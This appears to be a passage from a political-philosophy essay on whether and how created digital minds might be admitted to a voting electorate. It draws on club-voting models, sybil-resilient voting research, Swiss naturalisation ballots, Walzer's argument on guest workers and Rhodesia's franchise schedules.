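| Share of all voters who must agree | Founders needed for the first admission | Founders who can block it | Created minds who can block later admissions | Created minds who can admit others alone |
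|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 51 | 50 | 100 | 101 |
| Two-thirds | 67 | 34 | 51 | 200 |
| Three-quarters | 75 | 26 | 34 | 300 |
| Nine-tenths | 90 | 11 | 12 | 900 |

Under a two-thirds rule, created minds can block admissions once they make up more than a third of the electorate, and control admissions once they reach two-thirds. A higher threshold delays their control but gives them a veto sooner. That veto may threaten other created minds more than it threatens the founders. Minds admitted early might compete with later ones for work and computing power, and a creator with 51 loyal minds on the roll could keep out every rival's minds.

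The supermajority threshold does not limit how quickly created minds are admitted. A faction that has enough votes can admit fifty million of them in one day.

### What happens when voters think ahead

A founder who thinks ahead will consider how a newcomer would vote on taxes and also whom she would vote to admit. Economists have built several models of groups whose members think ahead in this way.

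Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, in *Voting for Voters* (2001), study a club that exists for a known number of periods. The founders and the pool of candidates are fixed, and nobody leaves after joining. At the start of each period, every member may vote for as many candidates as she likes, and one vote is enough to admit a candidate. In the simplest version, a member gains one point each period for every friend in the club and loses slightly more than one for every enemy. Everyone knows who likes whom.

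Any member can admit her friends without help, but Barberà and colleagues show that she may do better to wait, and may even want to admit an enemy. In one of their examples, a club lasts four periods and starts with a single founder, who has five friends. Each friend has one friend of his own, whom the founder dislikes. These five friends of friends all like d, who likes only e. The founder dislikes both d and e.

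If the founder admits his five friends at the start, they admit the five outsiders in the second period. The outsiders want to admit d but wait until the last period, because otherwise d would admit e, whom they dislike. Ignoring the tiny extra penalty for enemies, the founder scores 4 points.

The founder does better if he also admits e at the start. With e already in, the outsiders would have no reason to keep d out and would admit d as soon as they could. The founder's friends dislike d, so they don't admit the outsiders until the last period, when it is too late for the outsiders to admit anybody. The founder puts up with e for all four periods and still scores 11.

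In another example, two founders each have one friend, whom the other dislikes. Both founders do better if they wait until the last period to admit their friends. Each can hold the other to this by threatening to admit everyone else if the other admits a friend early. Two parties that can each manufacture loyal voters might reach a similar agreement. However, Barberà and colleagues doubt that members would always believe such threats, because carrying one out could ruin the club.

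The main results rest on the assumption that one vote is enough to admit a candidate, which is the opposite of a supermajority rule. They show that strategic admissions can occur even when members don't need each other's support. When members need that support, they have another reason to accept candidates they dislike, since they can trade those votes for help admitting their friends.

*Dynamic voting in clubs* (Roberts 2015, first circulated in 1999) assumes majority voting instead. People join in a fixed order, so a club of 100 always contains the first 100 people in the queue. People further back always favor a larger club over a smaller one more strongly than those ahead of them do. In each period the members vote on the club's next size, knowing that whoever is then a member will vote again.

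Under these assumptions, the member in the middle of the queue gets her way, because at least half the club will side with her against any alternative. The club either only grows or only shrinks until its size settles. But as the club grows, the middle position moves back along the queue, so the member who decides on the first expansion won't decide on the next.

This can make the club settle at a size that its own median member dislikes. Roberts gives an example about shrinking, which also works for growth. Suppose a club of 100 admits people in batches of ten and never expels anyone. Its median member would like 110 members, but the median member of a club of 110 would expand it to 130 and keep it there. Suppose each member's loss in a period is the square of the difference between the club's size and her ideal size. If the club stays at 100, today's median member loses 100 points in every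 period. If it expands to 110, she loses nothing in the next period and then 400 points in every period after that. She will refuse the ten newcomers she would have liked to admit unless she values each period less than a quarter as much as the one before it.

Roberts also looks at clubs in which every member would like fewer colleagues, such as a partnership dividing a fixed income. The median member of a club of 100 would most like to expel the newest 50. But that would leave her among the newest members of a club of 50, and the next vote might remove her. If she cares enough about the future, and being outside the club is bad enough, she won't vote to expel anyone. This gives created minds some protection against later expulsion, but only if the people who vote on it could plausibly be expelled next. It would not restrain human founders who expected to keep their own votes whatever happened.

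The fixed queue is the assumption least suited to manufactured voters. It reduces every dispute to how many members to have, but founders would mainly argue about whose minds to admit. A rich man who wants to admit a million copies of himself may strongly oppose admitting a million copies of his rival. Without the queue, the median member need not get her way, and the electorate might never become stable.

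Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, use a more general model that covers supermajorities. Society can be in any of several states, such as different constitutions or sets of voters, and each state has its own rule about which groups are large enough to change it. Acemoglu and his colleagues assume that people care much more about where society ends up than how it gets there, and that their preferences don't form cycles. Under these assumptions, a state is stable if no group with the power to change it prefers another stable state.

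In their best-known example, a king's elite chooses between absolute monarchy, constitutional monarchy and democracy. The elite likes constitutional monarchy best, and the middle class also prefers it to absolute monarchy. But constitutional monarchy would give the middle class enough power to bring in democracy, which the elite likes least, so the elite keeps absolute monarchy.

Founders could face the same trap. All 100 might be glad to have 200 created minds as fellow voters and still refuse them, because the 200 would then hold two-thirds of the votes and, under a two-thirds rule, could admit anybody they liked. If the founders trusted a limit on later admissions to hold, they might admit more minds now. The models therefore help explain why founders who don't think ahead can give away control in one vote, as the seven who helped the faction of 60 did, and why those who do think ahead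 may refuse minds they would otherwise welcome.

### Communities with fake members

Computer scientists have studied a related threat to online communities from fake or duplicate accounts, called "sybils". In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019), Gal Shahaf, Ehud Shapiro and Nimrod Talmon ask how large a majority a community should require when it knows roughly what share of its members are fake but can't tell which ones.

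The rule is meant to stop fake voters from changing the status quo against the wishes of most genuine members. In the worst case, every fake voter supports a proposal. If fakes make up a share σ of the voters and half of the genuine members also vote yes, the total yes share is σ + (1 − σ)/2, which equals 1/2 + σ/2. So if a proposal must win more than this share of all votes, it can't pass without a majority of the genuine members. If 10% of voters are fake, the threshold is 55%.

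*Safe Voting* (2020) shows that a supermajority rule is equivalent to adding extra votes for the status quo and then taking a simple majority. This threshold adds one extra vote for each fake. With 15 fakes among 150 members, a proposal must beat the opposition by more than 15 votes, which cancels out any help from the fakes.

The fakes can also all vote no, and then the threshold works in their favour.

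| Share of members who are fake | Votes a proposal must exceed | Genuine support it must exceed if every fake votes no |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| One-third | two-thirds | 100%, which is impossible |

Once a third of the members are fake, they can veto everything. Fifty created minds in an electorate of 150 would have the same veto under this rule, whether or not they were anybody's puppets. (Under the earlier rule, which needed only exactly two-thirds, it took 51.)

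Treating all options alike instead of favouring the status quo could avoid the veto, but turns out to be worse. Shahaf and his colleagues cite a result by Vincent Conitzer and others that only one rule without a status quo prevents anybody from gaining by creating fakes. That rule picks an option if everybody votes for it, and otherwise picks a winner at random.

The threshold of 1/2 + σ/2 assumes that everyone votes. Suppose all 15 fakes turn out but only 40 of the 135 genuine members do. Reaching 55% then takes 31 of the 55 votes, so the fakes need only 16 genuine supporters, or 40% of the genuine members who voted. *Safe Voting* extends the analysis to abstention, which matters for created minds because a creator could make sure all of its voters turn out.

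The threshold could protect a society against created minds that carry out their creators' will, if officials knew what share of the electorate these minds made up. Shahaf and his colleagues suggest estimating the share of fakes from a random sample of members, for instance by checking their Facebook profiles. Officials would find this much harder with created minds, because no profile would show whether a mind had formed its own political opinions. The community would also have to apply the threshold to every change in the law, because a supermajority for admissions does not limit the influence of creator-controlled minds that can already vote.

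Poupko, Shahaf and colleagues (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Conductance-Based Community Expansion*, consider how a community can grow without letting in too many fakes. They don't hold a vote on each candidate. Instead, they map who trusts whom, and admit a candidate only if the enlarged community meets three conditions:

- Each member has trust links with enough other members. The required number is a share α of the most links anyone has.
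- Links to corrupt members, who are real people willing to vouch for fakes, make up at most a share γ of the links that honest members have within the community.
- The community has no bottlenecks. However one divides it in two, a large enough share of the smaller side's links must cross the divide. The lowest such share, over all possible divisions, is the community's "conductance".

Suppose fakes and corrupt members together start as a share β of the community, with β below one-half. Poupko and colleagues prove that their share won't rise if the conductance stays above (γ/α) × (1 − β)/β. For example, suppose β is one-third, every member has at least half as many links as the best-connected one (α = 0.5), and 5% of honest members' links go to corrupt people (γ = 0.05). The conductance must then exceed 0.2, and a very well-connected community can reach at most about 0.5. The fakes alone can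 never exceed 30% of the members.

The method works because it is hard to make honest people trust fakes, however many a creator makes. He can give a million minds as many links to one another as he likes, but if only a few links connect them to everyone else, that bottleneck will be detectable. A related paper, *Genuine Personal Identifiers and Mutual Sureties for Sybil-Resilient Community Growth*, similarly concludes that a community can grow indefinitely while the share of fakes stays below a limit.

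Both conclusions depend on limiting how often honest members trust the wrong people. Poupko and colleagues consider this assumption realistic for human communities, but it is less safe for created minds, because a creator could design them to be charming and people may grow attached to them. A mind whose owner kept it away from other people would also be at a disadvantage on a map of trust, although its claim to a vote might be as strong as anyone's. Poupko and colleagues acknowledge that high conductance may require members to trust people they don't know, which would be hard to achieve in a country with 100 million voters.

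### Swiss votes on naturalisation

Citizens in some Swiss municipalities used to decide at the ballot box whether each foreign resident who applied for citizenship should get it. *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Jens Hainmueller and Dominik Hangartner, 2013) covers about 2,400 applicants in 44 municipalities that held such votes between 1970 and 2003.

Before each vote, the municipality sent voters a leaflet that described the applicants. Most voters probably knew little else about them, so Hainmueller and Hangartner could compare applicants whose descriptions were similar except for where they came from. They found that country of origin affected the result more than any other characteristic, including language skills, integration and economic circumstances. The share of "no" votes was about 40% higher for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than for similar applicants from richer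 countries in northern and western Europe. The gap was much larger in more xenophobic municipalities.

These were simple majority votes. The effect of a two-thirds rule would have depended on the level of opposition. If 30% of voters opposed a German applicant, about 42% would have opposed a similar Turkish one. Both would have won a simple majority, but only the German applicant would have reached two-thirds. If 40% opposed the German applicant and 56% the Turkish one, only the German applicant would have won a simple majority, and neither would have reached two-thirds.

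In July 2003 Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court ended these ballots with two rulings. In one, it found that Emmen, near Lucerne, had discriminated against rejected applicants from the former Yugoslavia in 2000, when voters accepted only Italians from a batch of applicants. In the other, about a proposal to introduce ballots in the city of Zurich, it held that applicants had a right to know the reasons for a rejection, which a secret ballot can't provide.

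Many municipalities then transferred the decision to their elected councils, which allowed Hainmueller and Hangartner to compare the two systems. Their later study, *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019), covers about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. Naturalisation rates rose by about 60% once politicians made the decisions, and they rose most for the more marginalised groups. Hainmueller and Hangartner argue that this happened because a voter can reject a qualified applicant out of prejudice without consequences, while a council has to justify the rejection and may have to defend it in court.

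The Swiss voters were deciding on a modest number of human neighbours who could not rapidly multiply, so fear of being outnumbered can't explain why a Turkish applicant did worse than an equally qualified German. Created minds might face the same kind of prejudice as well as a reasonable fear of their numbers, and nobody could separate the two in a ballot.

Giving the decision to a council that must give reasons for its decisions would probably make admission fairer. But the council would need criteria, and for created minds those would have to include something like an independence test. A creator would also find it easier to lobby or bribe a few dozen councillors than to win over two-thirds of the electorate.

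Swiss men also voted on whether to admit a whole class of people when they decided whether women could vote in federal elections. In 1959 about two-thirds voted no. In 1971 about 65.7% voted yes, which was enough because the constitution required a majority of the votes and of the cantons. A two-thirds threshold would have kept women out for even longer.

### Refusal without end

Under a two-thirds rule, any 34 of the 100 founders can keep out every created mind for as long as they like. They don't need to agree on a reason. Ten might think no machine can be conscious, fourteen might fear for their jobs, and the last ten might dislike the company that made the candidates. Answering one of these objections would win over at most fourteen of the 34, but that would be enough to admit the minds if the other 66 founders supported them.

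Thirty-four founders can also exclude a billion waiting minds as easily as they can exclude ten, so the rule can lead to the same result as a frozen franchise without anyone having voted to freeze it. This is a real possibility in the United States, where 11% of respondents supported AI rights in the June 2026 poll, about a sixth of the share needed for a two-thirds majority.

In the European Union, which Roberts uses as an example of a club, a single member can veto a candidate's progress. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005, but Greece blocked it for years over the country's name. The country changed its name in 2019, and the next year Bulgaria blocked it over a dispute about history and language. A candidate that meets one member's demand may still face a new demand from another.

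Some founders who block admission may have good reasons. If there is an 85% chance that a batch of minds has no interests, as in Schwitzgebel's example, refusing to admit them may be sensible, and a high threshold makes it less likely that such minds are admitted by mistake. But the same threshold still applies after the evidence has changed. A founder who first voted no out of caution can keep voting no out of habit or self-interest, and nobody can make her reconsider unless the law limits how long refusals can last.

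### Whether consent makes admission last

The best argument for supermajority admission is that voters are more likely to honour a decision that most of them supported. If 51 of 100 founders vote to admit a group of created minds, only two have to change their minds before most founders want to reverse the decision. If 67 vote to admit them, 18 would have to. The newcomers will have votes by then, but a large group of founders who felt cheated could still cause trouble outside elections.

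Events in New Caledonia offer some support for this. The 2024 bill, which much of the independence movement opposed, led to riots, while the 2026 change, which the territory's own Congress backed, took effect. But the later change was also much narrower, so consent may not be why it succeeded.

Consent also weakens the complaint of a founder who is later outnumbered. If she voted to admit the newcomers, knowing how many there were, it is hard to say that they wronged her by outvoting her. The 33 founders who voted no can still complain, and so can voters' children who were too young to take part. They have no stronger complaint than anyone else who loses a vote, unless the faction brought in the newcomers to outvote them. In that case the supermajority consented to creator capture, and the threshold should have protected the dissenters from it.

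A more basic problem is that the created minds have no say in the decision. Agreement among the founders can show that they will tolerate the result, but it can't justify excluding those who had no part in making it. Swiss men voted by a large majority in 1959 to keep women from voting, but their agreement gave women no reason to accept the decision. An arrangement that suits 100 founders and excludes a million capable minds may also be less stable than the founders expect, particularly if those minds run essential services such as power stations.

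## When a temporary exclusion becomes permanent

Under a two-thirds rule, a minority of founders can permanently deny created minds the vote by refusing each time admission is proposed. A rule that promises them the vote later can also exclude them permanently, depending on what must happen first and who can prevent it.

### Automatic, conditional and discretionary schedules

An automatic schedule gives a mind the vote once a set time has passed. A conditional schedule does so once a threshold is reached, such as when the mind passes an exam or when created minds pay a certain share of all taxes. A discretionary schedule leaves the timing to a legislature or the voters.

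In practice, the schedules differ most in what happens if the existing voters do nothing. Under an automatic schedule, the minds get the vote anyway. Under a discretionary one, they never get it, and a founder who would never support a permanent ban can keep thinking that next year would be a better time. Under a conditional one, the outcome depends on whether the minds can meet the condition by their own efforts.

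Automatic schedules fail when legislators change them before anyone qualifies, as France did in New Caledonia, or when most minds don't last until the date. Conditional schedules can fail without any change in the law. If a created mind may vote only once it has paid its own running costs for five years, but the law doesn't let it own money, it can never qualify. A relative condition can also stay out of reach. If created minds must own a tenth as much property as humans, and human property grows at the same rate as theirs, they never get closer to qualifying.

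### Walzer's argument against a class of permanent non-citizens

The political philosopher Michael Walzer made the best-known case against such an outcome in *Membership*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Spheres of Justice*. He wrote about countries like West Germany and Switzerland, which recruited foreign "guest workers" for unpleasant jobs, made them leave if they lost those jobs, and gave them no political rights. Those countries have since revised their policies, as Wellman notes in *Guest Workers*. Walzer compares the guest workers to the metics of ancient Athens, free foreigners who worked in the city and helped to defend it but could not expect citizenship for themselves or their children.

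His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state rules everyone who lives in its territory, works in its economy and has to obey its laws, whether or not they are citizens.
2. A state rules people democratically only if it has their continuing consent.
3. People can give continuing consent only if they have a say in what the state does, and eventually an equal say.
4. So a democracy must offer citizenship to everyone who lives and works there under its laws.

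Aristotle thought economic necessity, not politics, governed the lives of metics, the resident foreigners of Athens. Walzer answers that the citizens decided on war, public spending and the distribution of corn, and the metics had to live with the results. Created minds would be at least as exposed to political decisions, because the law would determine who may own their hardware and who may delete them.

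The usual objection to the second premise is that guest workers agreed to the terms when they signed their contracts. Walzer thinks a single act of agreement can justify a sale but not a government, because a government can change the rules afterwards. He also thinks someone who needs the job can't easily leave. And whatever a metic had accepted by moving to Athens, no contract could justify excluding his children, who had agreed to nothing, and created minds start out in the same position.

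Walzer allows one substitute for a vote. The workers' home countries could negotiate, and periodically renegotiate, treaties that guarantee the workers' rights. Most created minds would have no home country to negotiate for them.

His conclusion allows a graduated rule. He accepts stages on the way to citizenship, and "constraints of time and qualification", but not closing off citizenship altogether. He also rules out permanently excluding "a class of changing individuals", so a country can't escape the argument by replacing its guest workers every two years. By the same reasoning, a creator couldn't escape it by deleting minds before they qualify.

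The argument's implications are less clear for a wait that every mind completes. Children are also a class without votes whose membership keeps changing, and few people call their exclusion tyranny. But if the number of created minds doubled every year, a seven-year wait would leave more than 99% of them without a vote at any time. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* argues that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small share of those it governs, and that mass production of digital minds could quickly put a state in this position. That objection would apply even if every mind could eventually vote.

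Walzer also assumes that a state can control who enters, which might not be true of created minds. He gives countries wide freedom to decide whom to admit, and requires them to offer citizenship only to those they admit. Citizens who don't want new members can admit no one and do the unpleasant work themselves. But if a company can start a million minds without permission, voters would owe citizenship to a million newcomers they never chose to admit. His argument is safe to follow only where the state controls the creation of minds about as well as it controls its borders.

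### Minds made to serve

Walzer's premises don't depend on why somebody exists. He compares a state with guest workers to a family with live-in servants, whom the household treats as children but never allows to grow up. A mind built to be a household assistant fits that description well. But the assistant might not want a vote, and it would not exist if nobody had wanted an assistant.

Schwitzgebel raises the possibility of "happy slaves", AI persons designed to want no rights, but defers the question. Walzer's treatment of guest workers suggests an answer. Guest workers may decline citizenship, and many would, but their staying counts as acceptance of the laws only if they could have become citizens. The law could make created minds the same offer. A refusal built in by a creator is poor evidence of what the mind would otherwise choose. Still, an open offer takes nothing from existing voters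 while the minds decline it, and it protects any mind that comes to think differently.

The other difference supports a more serious reply to Walzer. A company might argue that its minds have good lives, and that it would never have made them if each had come with a right to vote. On this argument, the exclusion has not made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. In a 1982 example by Gregory Kavka, a couple have a child only because a rich man will pay them to hand the child over as a slave. If the child's life is worth living overall, the child is no worse off than if the couple had refused, but most people still think the child has been wronged.

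One answer is that the company is making the wrong comparison. Whether the mind would have been better off never existing may matter when deciding whether to create it. But once it is running, its survival doesn't depend on being denied a vote. Each year the voters decide whether to give it a vote, and its creation doesn't make excluding it any easier to justify.

The company's argument would also excuse a father who gave his son just enough food for a tolerable life, if he had decided in advance to have children only on those terms. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* points out that parents have to meet their children's basic needs as well as avoid harming them, and that those who create digital minds would take on similar duties. Even if the mind owes its creator some gratitude, the state, not the creator, rules it and owes it a say.

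The company could answer that if created minds must get the vote, it will make fewer of them, and some good lives will never happen. People who think it is good in itself to bring happy beings into existence will count this as a loss. But no existing mind suffers it, and it is at most a reason to choose terms that creators can accept. They might well accept a wait of several years before created minds can vote.

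### Rhodesia's income-tax schedule

Rhodesia, a British colony that is now Zimbabwe, shows how a conditional schedule for admission to the vote can amount to permanent exclusion. The people who wrote the schedule also controlled how quickly anyone could meet its conditions. In 1969 Rhodesia had about 230,000 Europeans and 4.8 million Africans. The Africans were not newcomers, so the case is not evidence for protecting a founding electorate.

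Southern Rhodesia's 1961 constitution divided voters between two rolls. The "A" roll had high requirements for income, property and education. Its voters, who were mostly white, elected 50 of the 65 members of parliament. The "B" roll had lower requirements, and its voters, who were nearly all black, elected the other 15. A system of cross-voting gave each roll a little influence over the other's seats. The British minister Duncan Sandys defended the plan by pointing out that Africans, who had no members, would get nearly a quarter of the seats (Hansard, 1961). But Wengraf noted in *Southern Rhodesia* that this was well short of the third they needed to block constitutional amendments.

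Neither roll formally excluded anyone by race, so enough Africans could in principle qualify for the "A" roll to become a majority on it. *The Rhodesian Constitutional Dispute* (Venter, 1976) concludes that the constitution implied eventual majority rule, at a pace that white voters could control. The white government declared independence without British consent in 1965, keeping most of the old constitution. Four years later it proposed a new one because it, too, expected the existing one to lead to majority rule. The justice minister, Desmond Lardner-Burke, said that this outcome would have been inevitable, according to *Enactment of New Constitution Bill and Related Legislation* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1970).

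The new constitution gave 50 seats to Europeans, a category that included everyone who was not African, and 16 to Africans. Africans could gain more seats, two at a time, as they paid more income tax. *Civics for All Rhodesians* (Hodson, 1977) explains that if Africans paid two-fifths as much as Europeans, they would have 20 seats, which is two-fifths of 50. If they paid as much as Europeans, they would have 50, the maximum. Lardner-Burke called this formula an "unemotional, exact arithmetical calculation". Even at parity, Europeans would have had half the seats, though they were less than 5% of the population.

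Harris reports in *The Changing Rhodesian Political Culture* that Africans paid about $1 in income tax for every $200 that Europeans paid. The formula would have given them a quarter of one seat for that. Since they started with 16, their payments had to reach 36% of what Europeans paid before they gained two more. The ratio of African to European tax had to grow 72-fold for those two seats and 200-fold for parity in seats.

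| Yearly growth in the ratio | First new seats after | Parity after |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 216 years | 268 years |
| 5% | 88 years | 109 years |
| 10% | 45 years | 56 years |

The choice of tax mattered as much as the threshold. The Spectator's *Towards a solution* (1970) pointed out that most government revenue came from other sources, such as sales tax and customs duties, which Africans also paid. It estimated that Africans contributed about 24% of all revenue. On that measure they had already earned their 16 seats, and would have gained more as their incomes rose.

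The government also had much control over those incomes. It spent ten times as much on a European child's schooling as on an African child's, and it restricted where Africans could own land or run a business. *Rhodesia* (1972), by Claire Palley, a specialist in Rhodesian constitutional law, quotes Ian Smith, the prime minister, as saying in the 1960s that it was not Rhodesia's policy to educate people to help them get the vote.

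In 1971 the British foreign secretary, Alec Douglas-Home, called the tax rule "a hopeless, unjustifiable arrangement" (Hansard, 1971), and Smith agreed to replace it. Under the new proposals, Africans would gain two seats each time the number of qualified African voters rose by 6% of the number of white voters. After parity, both groups would elect ten further members together. Palley estimated that this would bring parity in 2026 and majority rule in 2035 at the earliest (New Zealand Press Association, *'Majority rule in 2035'*, 1971). If African education grew more slowly, majority rule would still be many years away in 2071. African opponents added that white immigration would keep raising the number of African voters needed.

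A British commission found that most Africans rejected the terms, and the settlement failed. Black voters did not elect a majority of parliament until 1979, after years of guerrilla war, and none of the schedules had brought that about.

### Who may change the schedule

Anyone who can change a schedule can make it longer. When a member of the House of Commons asked in 1962 about greater political rights for Africans, the minister R. A. Butler answered that such legislation was a matter for the Southern Rhodesian government (Hansard, 1962). Mostly white voters had elected that government.

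Under the constitution of 1969, changing the number of seats required a two-thirds vote in each house. In the lower house that was 44 votes, and the Europeans had 50. In the Senate it was 16 of 23, so the ten European senators and three appointed ones would have needed the votes of only three of the ten African chiefs. Africans would have found it much harder to shorten the schedule. Even at parity, they would have needed at least 17 European votes to move beyond it.

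A long wait also gives legislators more chances to break the promise. If there is a 10% chance each year that they will extend the wait, a seven-year wait has a 48% chance of ending on time, and an eighteen-year wait has only a 15% chance.

Created minds who already have the vote may not defend those still waiting. If the number of created minds doubles every year, each new group that qualifies halves the earlier group's share of the votes held by created minds. Those earlier voters could prevent this by joining the human founders in lengthening the wait. African critics of the 1971 terms saw a similar danger, and complained that the qualifications would divide Africans by wealth.

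Early voters might be more generous to their own copies if they plan to make any. But they could admit those copies without admitting other new minds by making the vote hereditary. Athens did much the same after about 450 BC, when it limited citizenship to people with two citizen parents.

Lawmakers could discourage extensions of the waiting period by applying them to recently admitted voters too. Those voters would then oppose an extension, because they would lose their own votes. But this would also give a hostile government an easy way to disenfranchise them.

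### Fixed dates, proof and courts

If an exclusion has a fixed end date, like the ten-year sunset that Rost proposes for bans on AI personhood, those who want to continue it have to act to extend it. But a single date for all minds encourages creators to stockpile minds beforehand. A separate waiting period for each mind spreads admissions out, unless creators make all the minds at once.

The law could also require anyone who wants an extension to prove a specific danger, such as one company controlling most of the minds about to qualify. Each extension could last two years, and renewing it would require new evidence. This is better than letting legislators cite a general fear of being outnumbered, but governments can get used to renewing temporary measures. Rhodesia declared a state of emergency in November 1965, and successive governments, including the first ones elected by black voters,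 renewed it until 1990.

Somebody independent has to judge the evidence, which suggests a court. Britain relied on courts in 1961, when it gave up its reserved powers to disallow Rhodesian laws. A speaker in the parliamentary debate argued that judges whom ordinary people could turn to were a far better deterrent than powers nobody had ever used (Hansard, 1961). Yet Rhodesia's 1969 constitution barred the courts from striking down laws that conflicted with its declaration of rights. A Senate committee could object to such laws, but the Senate could pass them anyway if it thought them necessary in the national interest.

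Courts can protect a schedule for admitting created minds to the vote only if the founders can't easily take away the courts' power to protect it. Courts also need someone to bring the case. Where created minds are not legal persons, a mind waiting for the vote can't sue, so the law would have to let a guardian sue on its behalf.

### Representation during the wait

Guardians could also speak in the legislature for minds still waiting for the vote. A mind's creator is the worst choice of guardian, because a company that could cast votes for the minds it made would have all the power of creator capture without waiting for them to be admitted.

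Guardians whom the government favours are also risky, though they may be more independent than it expects. Hughes, in *Intelligence Note From the Director of the Bureau of Intelligence and Research*, warned in 1969 that the Rhodesian plan would halve the number of directly elected Africans. Colleges of chiefs, headmen and councillors would choose the rest of the African members, and the government counted on the chiefs for support. But Douglas-Home told the Commons that since 1969 the members chosen by the colleges had voted with the elected Africans against the government in every division of the lower house. They still lost because together they had only 16 votes against 50.

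Created minds waiting for the vote could instead elect a fixed number of delegates. Ten seats in a hundred would give them a voice without letting them outvote everyone else, however numerous they became. But the delegates risk becoming a substitute for equal votes. New Zealand created four Māori seats in 1867 as a five-year measure, later made them permanent, and kept the number at four until the 1990s, whatever the size of the Māori population.

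Another possibility is to give each mind a vote that grows in weight, from nothing at creation to a full vote after seven years. If the number of minds doubles every year, the average created mind would have about a fifth of a vote, whereas under an ordinary seven-year wait, fewer than one in a hundred could vote. But the growing vote would delay parity with human voters by only about 2.3 years instead of seven, so most of the protection provided by the ordinary wait would be lost.

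Delegates would be more useful if they could veto any extension of the wait. Britain asked for a similar safeguard in Rhodesia in 1968. Directly elected Africans would have held a quarter of the seats in parliament, enough to block constitutional changes. The Rhodesian government wanted chiefs to count towards the quarter, and the talks failed partly over this. A veto limited to the schedule would not give waiting minds control over anything else. But if one company had made most of them, its delegates could block an extension just when the founders had good reason to want one. A court could be allowed to set the veto aside in such a case, though it would first have to decide whether the company really controlled the minds.

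## Combining the rules and limiting creation

Lawmakers can combine admission rules so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. But no combination can guarantee the founders a fixed share of the vote and also give each of an unlimited number of created minds a vote of any real size. A society that wants both has to limit how many minds are created.

### Why the two standards conflict

Suppose H founders have one vote each, and the law guarantees them at least a share s of all voting weight. The total weight can then be at most H/s, which leaves created minds with at most H/s − H, or H(1 − s)/s, between them. If there are C created minds, the average one has at most H(1 − s)/(sC) of a founder's vote. With H and s fixed, this maximum falls towards zero as C grows.

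In the earlier example, a country has 100 million founders and one million created minds, whose number doubles every year and reaches 12.8 billion in less than fourteen years. If the founders keep half the vote, the average created mind then has at most 1/128 of a founder's vote. If they keep a third, this fraction rises to 1/64.

The law could distribute this weight in several ways. Each mind could have 1/128 of a vote, or one mind in 128 could have a full vote, which is what a seven-year wait would produce at that point. A lottery could also let each mind vote in one election out of 128. With an election every four years, each mind would vote about once every 512 years.

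The resistance standard lets the founders' share of the vote shrink slowly, but that doesn't solve the problem. If newcomers may add 1% to the voting roll each year, created minds will have about 14.5 million votes by the time there are 12.8 billion of them, or one vote for every 880 minds. The average voting weight of a created mind falls whenever their total weight grows more slowly than their number.

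If every created mind gets a full vote instead, the founders end up with less than 1% of the total, and control goes to whoever creates minds fastest. Suppose two creators start with the same number of minds, and one doubles that number every year while the other increases it by half. After ten years, the faster creator has almost eighteen times as many voters.

The two standards therefore conflict if having a vote means having some minimum amount of influence. If the minimum is a fraction m of a founder's vote, the founders can keep their share s only while there are no more than H(1 − s)/(sm) created minds. If founders keep half the vote and each created mind has a full vote, the limit is 100 million created minds. If their number doubled every year, it would pass that limit in under seven years. With a minimum of a tenth of a vote, the limit is a billion, which they would reach in about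 ten years.

### Half the vote as a collective voice

One reply is that tiny votes still add up. If 12.8 billion created minds hold half the total weight, no party can ignore them, and when they all agree, they need only one founder's support for a majority. A single vote rarely decides a large election, so most of a voter's influence comes from belonging to a group whose support politicians need. Democracies also tolerate some unequal weighting. California has nearly seventy times as many people as Wyoming but the same number of US senators.

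This is a good reply for interests that all created minds share, such as protection from arbitrary deletion. It is much weaker for minorities among them. One percent of the created minds would be 128 million individuals, more than the founding electorate, but would have only half a percent of the vote. The American comparison is also imperfect, because Californians can move to Wyoming, and they elect members of the House in rough proportion to their numbers.

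A fixed share also doesn't stop creator capture. Suppose created minds hold half the vote. If one company made 99% of them and all of those were loyal, it would control 49.5% of the vote and need the support of just over 1% of the founders for a majority. The independent created minds would lose nearly all their influence to the company's.

Lawmakers could require every law to win a majority among founders and a separate majority among created minds. The company could then block laws but could not pass any without a majority of founders. But either side could preserve an unjust law by refusing to change it, and the founders would have written most of the existing laws.

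The created minds might also refuse such terms. Rawls thought people have reason to cooperate on fair terms partly because nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this would hold for artificial persons, who could divide easily and exist in numbers limited only by computing power. A population 128 times the size of the founding electorate might honour a fixed share out of a sense of justice, but it would have little reason to fear the founders.

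### One scenario under each rule

Suppose one company has made 60% of the 12.8 billion created minds, and all the minds it made are loyal to it. Many smaller creators made the rest, which have views of their own. In the table below, the company's minds get 60% of whatever votes or places are open to created minds, unless a rule screens them out. The table also assumes that the independence test makes no mistakes and that the creator cap gives each founder one place for life to award to a created mind.

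| Rule | Founders' share of the vote | Company's share | Average created mind's vote | Resists swamping? | Avoids permanent exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open franchise | 0.8% | 60% | 1 | No | Yes |
| Frozen franchise | 100% | 0% | 0 | Yes | No |
| Seven-year wait | 50% | 30% | 1/128 | No, only delays it | Yes, for minds that last seven years |
| Creator cap | 50% | 30% | 1/128 | Yes, unless founders sell their places | No |
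| Independence test | 2% | 0% | 2/5 | Stops capture but not outnumbering | Yes, if minds that fail can be freed |
| Two-thirds vote, admission refused | 100% | 0% | 0 | Yes | No |
| Two-thirds vote, all admitted | 0.8% | 60% | 1 | No | Yes |
| Half the vote for created minds | 50% | 30% | 1/128 | Stops outnumbering but not capture | Yes, but with a shrinking vote |
| Wait and creator cap | 50% | 30% | 1/128 | Yes, unless founders sell their places | No |
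| Independence test and half the vote | 50% | 0% | 1/128 | Yes | Yes, but with a shrinking vote |

Several rules give the same average at this moment and then diverge. The company gains a majority a little over two years later under the seven-year wait, but under the cap its share stays at 30% unless more founders give or sell it their places.

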